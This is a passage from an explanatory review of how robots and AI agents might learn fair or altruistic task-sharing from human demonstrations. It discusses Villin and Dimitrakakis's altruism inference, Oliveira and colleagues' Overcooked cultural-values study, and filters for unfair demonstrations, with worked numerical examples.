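To use this method at the table, a designer could replace the three terms with the gap in items, the gap in minutes, the gap in effort and the time until the table is clear. But if the pair split the items 16/8, a learner that puts all its weight on equal minutes and one that puts it all on finishing early would both match them exactly and pass the stopping test. The mistake would show only after the designer transferred the weights to a table where A had to reach most of the items. There, one robot in B's place would dry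 the glasses and the other would stand still.

The method also assumes that the expert is fair. Blandin and Kash suggest learning from an admissions board with a reputation for fair practices. If the board were biased, the weights would reflect that bias just as well.

### What people choose for others

To decide which rules belong on the list, it helps to know which ones people use. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to act as a manager choosing one drink to serve to two guests. The participants could see how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example, the figures were as follows:

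| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 | 10 |

Someone who wants the smallest gap picks the first drink, and someone following the maximin rule, which favours whoever is worst off, picks the second. The third suits someone who wants the largest total, and the fourth suits someone who wants to make one guest as happy as possible. In most of the other choices, one drink was best by several rules, so Gates and colleagues used the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues to estimate how much weight each participant gave each rule across all their choices.

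Maximin described participants' choices best, though the choices were also consistent, to a lesser extent, with maximising the total and with reducing the gap. In later experiments with multi-step tasks, participants applied maximin to the whole task rather than to each step.

This evidence comes from people, but in a rather different situation. The manager doesn't drink anything and has nothing to gain, whereas A and B have to do the work they are dividing. This difference seems to matter, because participants' choices shifted towards the largest total when Gates and colleagues told them they were players in the task themselves. The wording may matter too. Gates and colleagues asked what *should* be done, and they note that asking what is "fair" tends to bring out more concern for equality and for people in need. No guest was needy or had worked harder than another, so we can't tell from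 the results what participants would have done about B's shoulder.

### Concern for others as a number

A list of rules leaves out people who follow no rule but are kind to each other. B might dry the glasses to spare A the trouble, or because B likes drying glasses. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to tell these apart. In their model, agent i in a group of n acts to maximise

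R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n−1) · Σ r_k

The sum runs over the other agents in the group. The intrinsic reward r_i is what agent i wants for itself, apart from any concern for others. The agent's concern for others, λ_i, is the weight it gives to their rewards relative to its own. Because the sum is divided by n − 1, λ_i multiplies the average of the others' rewards. An agent with λ = 0 is purely selfish. An agent with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and one with λ = −1 wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself.

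The learner must recover r_i and λ_i for every agent from behaviour alone. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the demonstrators play a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent responds to the others by choosing better actions exponentially more often, though not always, as in the model of Ziebart and colleagues. An ordinary Nash equilibrium, where everyone's strategy is a perfect best response, would give the learner less information. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi point out that a single Nash equilibrium can fit many sets of rewards, which may even describe different kinds of game.

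### Why the learner has to see people with different partners

Consider a single item that lies between A and B. A can take it or leave it for B. If the item costs A k_A to carry and costs B k_B, then taking it instead of leaving it changes A's reward by

g = λ_A · k_B − k_A

and A takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

Suppose that A takes such items 62% of the time, which means that g is 0.5. Perhaps carrying an item takes A one unit of effort and B three, and A has λ = 0.5, since 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Or perhaps A doesn't care about B at all but likes the exercise, so that carrying an item is worth half a unit to A. More recordings of the same pair will estimate the 62% more precisely, but they will never show which explanation is right. Watching B gives a second number, g for B, but B's concern for A is also unknown, so there are four unknowns (k_A, k_B, λ_A and λ_B) and only two numbers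 to determine them.

Now let A work with C, who can carry an item for one unit. If A was being considerate to B, A has less reason to help C, so g is 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5 and A takes 38% of the items. If A likes the exercise, the partner makes no difference, and A still takes 62%.

The learner doesn't know C's costs in advance either, but it can work them out once it has seen all three pairs: A with B, A with C and B with C. Each pair provides two numbers, which makes six, and there are six unknowns, a cost and a λ for each person. In general this is enough to find them all, as long as the three people differ. If items were as hard for C as for B, A would treat B and C alike, and seeing A with C as well as with B would reveal nothing new about A.

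Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a similar result for Markov games, where actions have later consequences. They first show that with one fixed group the intrinsic rewards are ambiguous even if the learner already knows every λ. For instance, an agent would behave the same if its reward also included a bonus for reaching a certain state and an equal penalty for leaving it, adjusted for the lower weight of later rewards. A new partner who behaves differently changes the probabilities of the states that the agent's actions lead to. The bonus and penalty then generally no longer cancel out, so the learner can rule out that reward function.

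The proof requires that each agent appears in at least two groups, and that the groups are different enough. Formally, this is a condition on the rank of a matrix. In the conference version of the paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) explain that agents must behave meaningfully differently from one group to the other. If the condition holds, the behaviour determines every λ exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to an added constant, which doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. One additional agent and three groups can be enough, whatever the size of the group. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of each action in each state, which it cannot get from a finite set of recordings.

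It also depends on two assumptions about people. One is that a person's λ is the same for every partner. If A likes B more than C, A may help B more for that reason, and comparing A's help to B and C no longer separates concern from a taste for exercise. In the example above, each person would have a separate λ for each partner, making nine unknowns for six numbers. Adding people wouldn't help, since each new person adds more unknowns than numbers. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman's evidence that people care about inequality differently with friends and with strangers suggests that this is a real problem. Villin and Dimitrakakis say the assumption could be relaxed but keep it for simplicity.

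The other assumption is that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. But suppose A has λ = 0.5 and doesn't know about B's shoulder. A thinks that an item costs B one unit, so g is −0.5 and A leaves most of the items. A learner that knows about the shoulder, and assumes A does too, would solve 3λ − 1 = −0.5 and conclude that λ is about 0.17, underestimating A's concern for B. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) drops this assumption and models team members who learn each other's goals by watching each other work.

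### From recordings to estimates

With a limited number of recordings, the learner can only infer which values are more probable. Villin and Dimitrakakis give two ways to compute a posterior over the rewards and the λs.

The direct reward posterior applies Bayes' rule in the usual way. The learner proposes a set of intrinsic rewards and λs, solves the game to find out how agents with those values would behave, and multiplies together the probabilities of all the recorded actions:

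P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · Π π*(a | s)

where π* is the equilibrium for the proposed rewards R. This takes a lot of computing, since the learner has to solve a new game for every proposal. It also requires the demonstrators to be in equilibrium, which real people may not be.

The policy-oriented reward posterior splits the work in two. The learner first estimates, from the recordings alone, how likely each agent is to take each action in each state. It then looks for rewards that would make this behaviour nearly optimal, and gives them the probability

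P(R | π) ∝ P(R) · exp(−c · gap)

Here π is the estimated behaviour, the gap measures how far π is from optimal under the rewards R, and c sets how severely the learner penalises that gap.

For the gap, Villin and Dimitrakakis recommend one of their own design, the policy stability gap. To calculate it, the learner takes the other agents' behaviour as given and works out how agent i would respond if the proposed rewards were right. It compares this predicted response, σ_i, with the agent's estimated behaviour, π_i, adds up the differences over all the states, and keeps the total for the agent that fits worst:

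gap = max_i Σ_s D_KL( π_i(· | s) ‖ σ_i(· | s) ), with σ_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q_i(s, a))

Q_i(s, a) is the reward agent i can expect, now and later, from taking action a in state s. β sets how reliably agents choose the better action. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

In the example of A and C, suppose the recordings show that A takes 38% of the items. A proposal that A is considerate predicts 38%, so its gap is zero. A proposal that A likes exercise predicts 62%, and its gap is about 0.12. If the two proposals had equal priors, the exercise proposal would be about six times less probable than the considerate one with c = 15, the value in the first version of the paper.

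Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried a more traditional gap, which measures how much any agent could gain by changing its behaviour. Its weakness, which Ng and Russell found in single-agent IRL, is that a constant reward fits any behaviour perfectly. Under the policy stability gap, a constant reward predicts random behaviour, so it fits only when people act at random.

### Tests on simulated agents

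In the first version of the paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis report tests on small random games with five states and three actions. Their three agents had λ values between −1 and 1 and the same intrinsic reward, one point for a certain action in a certain state. They computed how each pair would play and generated recordings of 100 steps. Only one of the methods they compared consistently separated λ from the intrinsic reward. It combined the policy-oriented posterior with the policy stability gap and a sampler that uses gradients to find probable values. This method did better when the three agents were regrouped into different pairs than with one fixed pair.

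They then tried a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs fetch tomatoes, cook soup, carry plates and deliver the result, and a chef gets one point for each soup they deliver. In the first version this kitchen had 390 states, and three agents with hidden λs of 0, 0.5 and 1 worked in it in pairs. The table gives the average errors after 3,072 recordings, on a scale where random guessing scores 1:

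| Agents in the recordings | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| Three agents, regrouped | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With a fixed pair, the estimates of λ were worse than guessing, even with this much data. Regrouping greatly reduced the error, but at 0.46 it was still almost half that of a guess. Each recording was 1,000 steps long, so the learner saw more than three million steps, and Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the method may need too much data where demonstrations are expensive.

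The newest version includes a harder test, in which the agents can have different intrinsic rewards and the kitchen has 3,420 states. The hidden λs lie between −0.25 and 0, so the chefs range from selfish to slightly hostile. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested whether a learner that had seen only such chefs could produce a considerate one. To do this, the learner has to infer each chef's intrinsic reward and then combine it with a higher λ. They report that this works when the learner has seen the chefs in different groups. Without regrouping, trying to produce a cooperative agent could result in one that worked against its partner, because the learner can mistake hostility for part of a chef's intrinsic reward. For example, if a chef blocks the other's way to the pot out of hostility, and the learner concludes that the chef simply likes standing there, an agent designed to help that chef will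 help block the pot.

This is the paper's most useful result for a robot that learns from people who treat each other badly, because it suggests that the robot could learn what the people want without also learning how little they care about each other. But the newest version also reports that the methods have trouble when the demonstrators act almost at random. They also have trouble when the demonstrators act almost perfectly, because people who never make a mistake don't show how much they prefer one action to another. The estimates also depend on the prior over rewards. When it was almost uniform, the estimates of the intrinsic rewards were no better than guessing. The estimates of λ were more sensitive to the method's settings than those of the intrinsic rewards.

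### Altruism is not fairness

The first version of the paper called λ a fairness level and had "fairness" in its title. The newest version says "altruism" instead, which is more accurate. Suppose an agent can choose between keeping 10 points while its partner gets nothing, and taking 5 points each. With λ = 1, the first option is worth 10 + 0 and the second 5 + 5, so the agent is indifferent. With λ = 0.5 it would rather keep everything, and with λ = 2 it would rather give everything away. If it keeps x of the 10 points, its reward is x + λ(10 − x), which is a straight line in x. The best choice is therefore at one end or the other, and no value of λ makes the even split the agent's favourite. (An inequity-averse agent with Fehr and Schmidt's β at 0.6 does prefer it, by 5 to 4.)

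The same thing happens at the table if each unit of effort counts as a reward of −1. When A takes an item from B, A uses one unit of effort and spares B three, so A benefits if its λ is above 1/3. A would clear all 24 items whether its λ were 0.4 or 1. B would take an item back only if its λ were above 3. So if A and B care about each other as much as about themselves, they will agree that A should do everything, which takes the least total effort but is hardly fair.

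For two people, then, an agent with λ = 1 cares only about the total, regardless of who gets what. In a larger group of n people, an agent cares only about the total when λ = n − 1. In a group of three, an agent with λ = 1 gives each of the others half the weight it gives itself.

Other researchers separate concern for others' welfare from concern for fairness. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026) name altruism and fairness as separate preferences in the title of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) use one formula that rewards an agent when the others do well on average and another for Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. They gave these preferences to simulated agents in games where somebody has to do unrewarded work, such as cleaning a river so that apples can grow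 for everyone. The most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing, so they also report what the worst-off agent received.

Their agents never see each other's rewards. Each one learns what it finds rewarding itself and judges the others' situations by that, so the method doesn't have to assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. But a robot built this way could make a serious mistake about B, because if it finds the items easy to carry, it will assume that B does too.

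Concern for others can be made sensitive to distribution by having the agent add up the logarithms of the payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) define a fair altruistic utility this way in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*. A logarithm grows more slowly as the payoff rises, so an additional point adds more to the total when it goes to whoever has less. With logarithms and λ = 1, the agent above would prefer the even split, which is worth ln 5 + ln 5, or about 3.2. A nine–one split is worth about 2.2, and keeping everything is the worst possible choice. To apply this to effort, a designer would first have to convert each person's burden into a positive quantity, such as the energy they have left, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

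λ is still useful. It can represent people's tendency to make sacrifices to raise the group's total, which the economists Charness and Rabin found in work that Villin and Dimitrakakis cite. It can also distinguish a person who does extra work out of kindness from one who enjoys the work. But it can't represent a person who wants the work shared evenly.

The tests could not have revealed this problem, because Villin and Dimitrakakis generated all the demonstrations from the model they were fitting. Each simulated agent had a fixed λ and knew the others' intrinsic rewards, and each pair played the equilibrium the theory describes. The results show that the method can recover these values when the model is true, but not that people behave this way. Oliveira and colleagues (2025), by contrast, studied human players.

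Suppose a learner with this model watches A, who dislikes inequality and always chooses 18/6. The learner treats the probability of each division as exponential in A's reward, which is (3λ − 1) · a plus a constant, and finds the λ that gives A an average of 18 items. If each unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7, as in the model of Ziebart and colleagues, λ is roughly 0.38. The fitted model matches the average, but it makes 24/0 the most likely division, more than twice as likely as 18/6. A robot that took A's place and maximised this reward would clear the whole table.

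## Learning a group's sharing habits from a cooking game

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on simulated chefs. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, instead recorded 300 people playing another version of *Overcooked* and trained agents on the recordings. They wanted to find out whether an agent can learn a group's sharing habits by watching its members, much as a child does. The idea builds on earlier research by two members of the team, who had found signs of altruism in children as young as 19 months and linked it to parents' beliefs and cultural background (Joseph, 2025, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*).

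The participants were US residents, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier studies had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average, so Oliveira and colleagues expected them to help more in the game.

### The unequal kitchen

Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen for 60 seconds. A chef makes soup by putting three onions in a pot, then fills a bowl and delivers it, which earns 10 points. The screen shows each chef's score and the time left.

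The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left chef can leave an onion for the right chef on a square between the two halves of the kitchen, called the cooperation bridge. The onions never run out, so the left chef gives up only time by helping, but in a one-minute round that can mean delivering fewer soups.

Each participant played three rounds. They didn't know that a computer program, or bot, controlled the other chef.

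| Round | Participant's side | What the bot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left (onions near) | Called for help from the right |
| 2 | Right (onions far) | Either left onions on the bridge or never did |
| 3 | Left (onions near) | Called for help from the right |

The call for help was an exclamation mark that appeared on the bridge whenever the bot walked past it empty-handed. In round 2, each participant got either the helpful bot or the selfish one at random.

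### How much people shared

In round 1, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered (standard deviation 0.21), and Latino participants shared 0.24 (standard deviation 0.28). An analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between averages, gave F = 11.81 and P < 0.001, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two groups shared at the same rate. But both rates were low, since each soup takes three onions. Latino participants gave away about one onion for every 12 they cooked, and White participants gave away about one for every 21.

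The groups also overlap a great deal. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the gap is 0.40 standard deviations. According to a footnote, gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8% of the variation in sharing. A participant's group is therefore a poor guide to how much they will share.

People who had met the helpful bot in round 2 shared more in round 3 than in round 1 (F = 26.89, P < 0.0001), an increase that Oliveira and colleagues describe as "two times more" onions per soup. People who had met the selfish bot shared about as much as before (F = 0.61, P = 0.44). Latino participants still tended to share more in the later rounds, but the gap between the groups was statistically significant only in round 1.

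So one minute with a generous partner changed people's sharing by at least as large a factor as the initial difference between the two groups, about 1.7. This fits poorly with a model like Villin and Dimitrakakis's, where each person has a fixed concern for others. Participants may have been returning a favour, or the helpful bot may have shown them that people use the bridge in this game. The agents could not have learned either response, because Oliveira and colleagues trained them only on round 1.

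### From recordings to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues first cut the round 1 recordings into short traces, each beginning when the participant picks up an onion and ending when they drop it in their own pot or on the bridge. They removed the moments when the participant stood still, and labelled each trace by where the onion went and which group the participant belonged to. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. From these they made four datasets: one for each group, one of altruistic traces and one of non-altruistic traces.

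These counts imply more sharing than the averages do. If 476 onions went to the bridge and 2,482 into pots, participants gave away about 0.58 onions for every three they cooked, far above either group's average per soup. This is possibly because some people gave away many onions but delivered no soup, so they had no average per soup. Oliveira and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but it may matter for the agents, because a learner that pools traces gives the most weight to the people who carried the most onions.

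The learner doesn't see the whole screen. It receives 18 numbers, or features, which Oliveira and colleagues chose by hand:

| Feature | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position relative to the onion store | 2 |
| Position relative to the bridge | 2 |
| Position relative to the stove | 2 |
| Direction the agent is facing | 4 |
| Place on the shortest path to the stove, with an onion in hand | 4 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge | 1 |
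| Whether there are onions in the pot | 1 |
| Whether the agent has an onion | 1 |
| Whether the other agent has an onion | 1 |

A small neural network with a hidden layer of 200 units turns these numbers into a single reward. In the method of Ziebart and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of the features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can also represent interactions between features. For example, facing the bridge might add to the reward only when the chef is holding an onion.

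Training starts from random network weights and repeats four steps:

1. The network assigns a reward to every state.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a policy to collect as much of this reward as it can.
3. The learner works out how often that policy visits each state, and subtracts this from how often the people in the recordings visited it.
4. It adjusts the network to raise the reward of states that people visited more often than the policy did, and to lower the reward of states they visited less often.

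Suppose that 10 of every 100 human traces end at the bridge, but only 2 of every 100 runs of the current policy do. The difference for that final state is +0.08, so its reward goes up. If the other 90 human traces and 98 runs end at the pot, the difference there is −0.08, so the pot's reward goes down. The next policy should use the bridge more often. Once the visit rates match, the differences are zero and the rewards stop changing. Like the method of Ziebart and colleagues, this method is meant to reproduce the rate of sharing in the data, whatever that rate is.

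Oliveira and colleagues ran this procedure four times, once for each kind of behaviour, and so obtained four reward functions.

### The sharing ratio

To compare the four reward functions, Oliveira and colleagues took examples of people carrying an onion to the bridge and to the pot, and calculated how much reward each route would earn. For a route τ with n steps and a reward function rf, the average reward is

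ART(τ, rf) = (1/n) · Σ norm(rf(t))

The sum runs over the steps t, and "norm" rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The sharing ratio is then

SR = ART(sharing route) / ART(cooking route)

If the average reward is 0.4 for the steps to the bridge and 0.8 for the steps to the pot, the ratio is 0.5. A higher ratio means the reward function more strongly favours sharing.

As expected, the non-altruistic agent had the lowest ratio, followed by the agent trained on White participants, the agent trained on Latino participants and the fully altruistic agent. Even the non-altruistic agent's ratio was above zero, because some rewarded features, such as holding an onion, occur on both routes.

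Oliveira and colleagues also found that both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the pot, which is how players score points. The Latino group's reward function assigned a higher value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other agent holding an onion.

The sharing ratio only indirectly measures what an agent will do. The University of Washington's announcement of the study reports that the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions, but the ratio compares rewards, not the number of onions given away. It also uses the average reward per step, while the agent tries to maximise its total reward. For example, if a three-step walk to the bridge earns 0.6 per step and a six-step walk to the pot earns 0.5 per step, the ratio is 1.2, even though the walk to the pot earns 3 points in total and the walk to the bridge only 1.8.

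### Six new kitchens

An inferred reward function should still be useful when the kitchen's layout changes. To test this, Oliveira and colleagues made six new layouts by changing the positions of the player, the onion store and the counters. They then applied the reward functions from the original kitchen without further training.

In three of the six new layouts, as in the original, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it. Sharing took more steps in two and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained agent had a higher sharing ratio than the White-trained agent in all six. Both agents had fairly high ratios in layouts where sharing took fewer steps.

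This is useful evidence that the difference between the two reward functions doesn't depend on one kitchen layout. But a reversed order would have been surprising, because the new kitchens contain the same bridge, pot and onions, and the Latino reward function already assigned a higher value to an onion on the bridge. Oliveira and colleagues had no recordings of people in the new kitchens, so they couldn't check whether either group would share as much there as its agent did. They acknowledge that an agent trained by ordinary supervised learning would also reproduce each group's average in the original game. They argue that their agent generalises better, but they don't report how a supervised agent performs in the new layouts.

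### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues then tried a harder test outside the cooking game, called "keep or donate". The agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, each loses 1 unit to expenses with probability 0.8, or 2 units with probability 0.2. On paydays, which come every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives only 2. At each step, the agent can keep its money or donate one unit.

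The kitchen's reward function can't be used directly in the new problem, which has no onions or stoves. Oliveira and colleagues adapted it by hand, replacing "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource", and kept the values learned in the kitchen. Every agent's reward for having the resource is 1. The reward for the other agent having it is 0.08 for the White-trained agent, 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent, 0 for the non-altruistic agent and 1 for the fully altruistic agent.

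Oliveira and colleagues also added a penalty of −1 whenever the agent's own balance fell to zero. Each agent then trained on the new problem for 100,000 episodes using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, to find a policy that suited its values.

Over 100 test episodes, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. It still did when Oliveira and colleagues doubled the episode length and when they made large expenses more or less common. In the example episodes, the agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

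A rough calculation helps explain this pattern. Suppose the other agent has nothing, and a donated unit keeps it solvent for one step. The Latino-trained agent gains 0.27 from this. If the gift later makes it run out of money one step sooner, it loses 1 for not having the resource and another 1 for the penalty. Donating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of this is below 0.27/2, or 13.5%. For the White-trained agent, the limit is 4%. Both agents should donate when they are rich, but the Latino-trained agent should also donate at lower balances.

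The agents' apparent sensitivity to need therefore comes largely from the design of the problem. The "has the resource" feature only records whether a balance is above zero. If the other agent has one unit and the donor has 40, another donation brings no immediate reward. The agents donate to someone who has run out because only then does a gift change the feature, and they wait until they are rich because of a penalty that was not learned from the participants.

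The figures 0.08 and 0.27 are also doubtful measures of how much people valued the other chef having something. A trace ends when the onion lands on the bridge, before the other chef can pick it up. Any onion the other chef holds during a trace must therefore have come from an earlier gift or from that chef's own store. Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a learner might account for a gift by valuing the onion on the bridge, the other chef having an onion, or some mixture of the two. The choice may make little difference in the kitchen, but it makes a large difference in the money problem, because Oliveira and colleagues carried over only the value of the other chef having an onion. A reward function that fitted the recordings equally well but put all the value on the onion being on the bridge would have produced an agent that never donates.

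Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias. Their extra tests changed the episode length and the expenses but left the association as it was.

### What the recordings leave out

The paper is mainly about altruism, but Oliveira and colleagues also say that the game has an element of fairness, because the left chef has an unearned advantage and can reduce it. They suggest that the learned reward functions may implicitly capture this. That is unlikely, because the features leave out both scores, the time remaining, the call for help and how far the other chef has to walk. The learner can't distinguish a participant who shared only until the scores were level from one who shared the same number of onions at random moments. The agents can learn that an onion on the bridge is valuable, but they can't learn to stop sharing when the other chef has caught up.

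The agents also learned only from traces of the chef with the advantage, who decides whether to help. Participants played the disadvantaged side in round 2, but Oliveira and colleagues didn't train the agents on that round. A robot that shares a job will sometimes need help itself, and then it has to know when it can reasonably ask and how much to accept. The two chefs also have no common job to divide, because they have separate kitchens and separate scores.

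The motive for sharing is hard to identify because every participant met the same kind of bot in round 1. Some people may have put onions on the bridge out of kindness, while others may have been curious about the green square or thought that a flashing request was part of the task. Villin and Dimitrakakis's work suggests distinguishing these motives by varying the partner. If people share less when the other chef's onions are close to the stove, they are probably responding to the other chef's difficulty. If they share just as much, they may simply like using the bridge.

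The two groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 77.9% of the White participants and 51.8% of the Latino ones. In the supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared more than women in round 1. They describe this difference both as "about 10% more" and as double the difference between the cultural groups. If double means about 0.2 onions per soup, the gender balance alone would produce a gap of about 0.05 between the groups, or half of what they observed. If the 10% is a relative difference, the effect of gender balance would be tiny. They report that Latino participants still shared significantly more after they controlled for gender.

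But they describe no such adjustment for training the agents, which learned from each group's unadjusted traces. The "Latino" agent may therefore differ partly because it learned from more men, even though gender isn't among the 18 features.

### The caveats of Oliveira and colleagues

Oliveira and colleagues discuss several other limits. They measured people's behaviour but didn't ask about their beliefs or intentions. They studied two groups and one kind of altruism, in a simple game where the generous choice was obvious. They note that real situations may have no clearly right answer.

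Participants received two dollars for about ten minutes, whatever their score, so giving away an onion lost them points but no money. Oliveira and colleagues say this may have increased the difference between the groups, and they suggest repeating the study with pay that depends on the number of soups.

They also point out that no people have played the donation game. They would call the agents "culturally misaligned" if Latino and White participants didn't differ in that game the way the agents do. One reason to worry about this is a 2007 study by Cronk, in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If describing a game differently can change how the same people play it, their behaviour with onions may be a poor guide to their behaviour with money.

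An agent that learns from a group can also learn the group's prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that filters could monitor the agent's training input and its later behaviour, but they did not build any. They also warn that someone could use such an agent to win a person's trust under false pretences by imitating that person's cultural identity.

### Claims about wider use

An earlier version of the paper, from December 2023, referred to "moral machines" and claimed the first demonstration that agents could potentially learn values continually from people. The published version adds the donation problem, drops "moral" from the title and calls the work a proof of concept. Meltzoff, the psychologist on the team, also calls it a proof of concept in Joseph's article.

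Rajesh Rao, the senior author, is more optimistic in the University of Washington's announcement. He expects the approach to scale as the amount and variety of data grow, and suggests that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. The experiment tested neither claim, since it didn't vary the amount of data or use a commercial model. It also leaves open whether an agent should adopt a group's average.

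*A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), an article from San Diego State University, the university of one of the co-authors, reports no new experiments. According to the article, the researchers want such systems to recognise context and stay flexible rather than categorise individuals. The agents in the study don't yet do this. Each has one reward function for a whole group, and none of the 18 features would let it respond differently to a partner who has just helped it and one who has refused.

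## Finding and removing unfair demonstrations

Londoño and colleagues propose that a robot should not imitate grossly unfair demonstrations, but they don't explain how to find them. Filtering means removing some demonstrations, or giving them less weight, before the learner trains. This is needed because a learner that matches the overall distribution of a mixed set of demonstrations learns a blend of the good and bad demonstrators' behaviour, as Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama show in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020). If one partner exploits the other in a fifth of the pairs, roughly a fifth of what the robot learns will be exploitation.

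A filter for shared work would need six steps:

1. Attribute each action to a person.
2. Adjust for ability and circumstances.
3. Score the division.
4. Compare the score with a threshold.
5. Drop the demonstrations that fail, give them less weight, or ask a human about them.
6. Audit what remains.

Nobody seems to have tested such a filter on recordings of people sharing a job. The case for each step therefore rests on reasoning rather than test results, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

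### Who did what, and what they could do

Suppose 24 items go into the crates. A carries ten of them all the way, B carries four all the way, and A brings the other ten to the middle of the table, where B takes over. If whoever finishes an item gets the credit, the split between A and B is 10/14. If they share credit for the handovers, it is 15/9, and if whoever starts an item gets the credit, it is 20/4. Timing how long each person holds an item avoids choosing a rule for handovers, but it gives slower workers more credit. Tracking errors can also distort the split. If the software swaps the two people's identities when they cross paths halfway through the task, a steady 18/6 split is recorded as 12/12.

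Adjusting for ability keeps pairs with a slow member from being wrongly judged unfair, but a careless adjustment makes any division look fair. Suppose A moves six items and B moves eighteen in nine minutes, and A spends most of that time sitting down. A designer who defines ability as items moved per minute of the recording gets 0.67 for A and 2 for B. Shares in proportion to these abilities are 6 and 18, which match the actual division. Any other division would also pass, because dividing both counts by the same nine minutes doesn't change their ratio. The designer should measure speed only while a person is handling an item, or in a separate test. A's speed is then four items a minute and B's is still two. If both worked for equal time, A would move 16 items and B would move 8, so six is clearly too few for A.

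A camera over the table can't show that B cooked earlier or that A offered to do more. Designers who make their own recordings can ask both people about such things afterwards. Those who use recordings from elsewhere can't, so they have a good reason to reject only extreme cases.

### Scores and thresholds

A designer might drop any demonstration in which someone moves under 40% of the items. With 24 items, a demonstration is then kept only if each person moves at least ten. The table compares this item-based score with time and effort scores for A and B, where B is half as fast as A and spends three times as much effort on each item. The time and effort scores are the smaller burden divided by the larger, so 1 means the burdens are equal.

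| Items (A/B) | Smaller share of items | Time score | Effort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/18 | 25% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 12/12 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 16/8 | 33% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 18/6 | 25% | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The 40% rule rejects the 16/8 split, in which both people work for four minutes, but keeps the 12/12 split, in which B works for six minutes and A for three. It also can't distinguish 18/6 from 6/18, although 6/18 is by far the worst division for B. A robot trained on the demonstrations this filter keeps would divide the work into equal counts with every slow partner.

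Time and effort scores do better, but the designer still has to choose a threshold. If both scores must be at least 0.25, only the 6/18 split fails. This threshold suits Londoño and colleagues' proposal, since that split is unfair under every fairness rule and few demonstrations are lost. If both scores must be at least 0.6, the 12/12 split also fails. The stricter threshold catches small unfairnesses that add up over many jobs, but it requires the designer to take a side on a question that reasonable people dispute, and it relies more on the estimate of B's effort. If an item takes B two units of effort, not three, the effort score of 12/12 is 0.5, and that of 18/6 falls from 1 to 0.67.

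### When help looks like an intrusion

Londoño and colleagues point out that when a disabled person moves fewer items than their non-disabled partner, the partner isn't necessarily being treated unfairly. In their example, the partner eventually leans over to help, which may be welcome here but could be intrusive with someone else.

The case is especially hard for a filter because the helpful movement can be what makes the division fair. Suppose twelve of the items lie in front of A and twelve in front of B, and after three minutes A has finished and B has six left. If A now reaches over to help, A clears four of the six and B clears two, and they finish a minute later with a 16/8 split. A filter that requires equal counts rejects this recording, and so does one that penalises reaching into the other person's half. If A instead watches B work alone for three more minutes, the split is 12/12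 and neither person has reached into the other's half, so the recording passes both filters. A robot trained on the recordings that pass would learn to watch instead of helping.

B's reaction is better evidence than A's movement. B might slide an item towards A or snatch it back. Software can misread such signs, and Londoño and colleagues suspect that detecting whether people are comfortable around a robot is too difficult for a first step. They conclude that robots will have to rely on people to tell them when they are being unfair. For a recorded demonstration, that means asking B whether the help was welcome and storing the answer with the recording. The answer applies only to B, since another person with the same bad shoulder might have resented A's help.

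### Unusual is not the same as unfair

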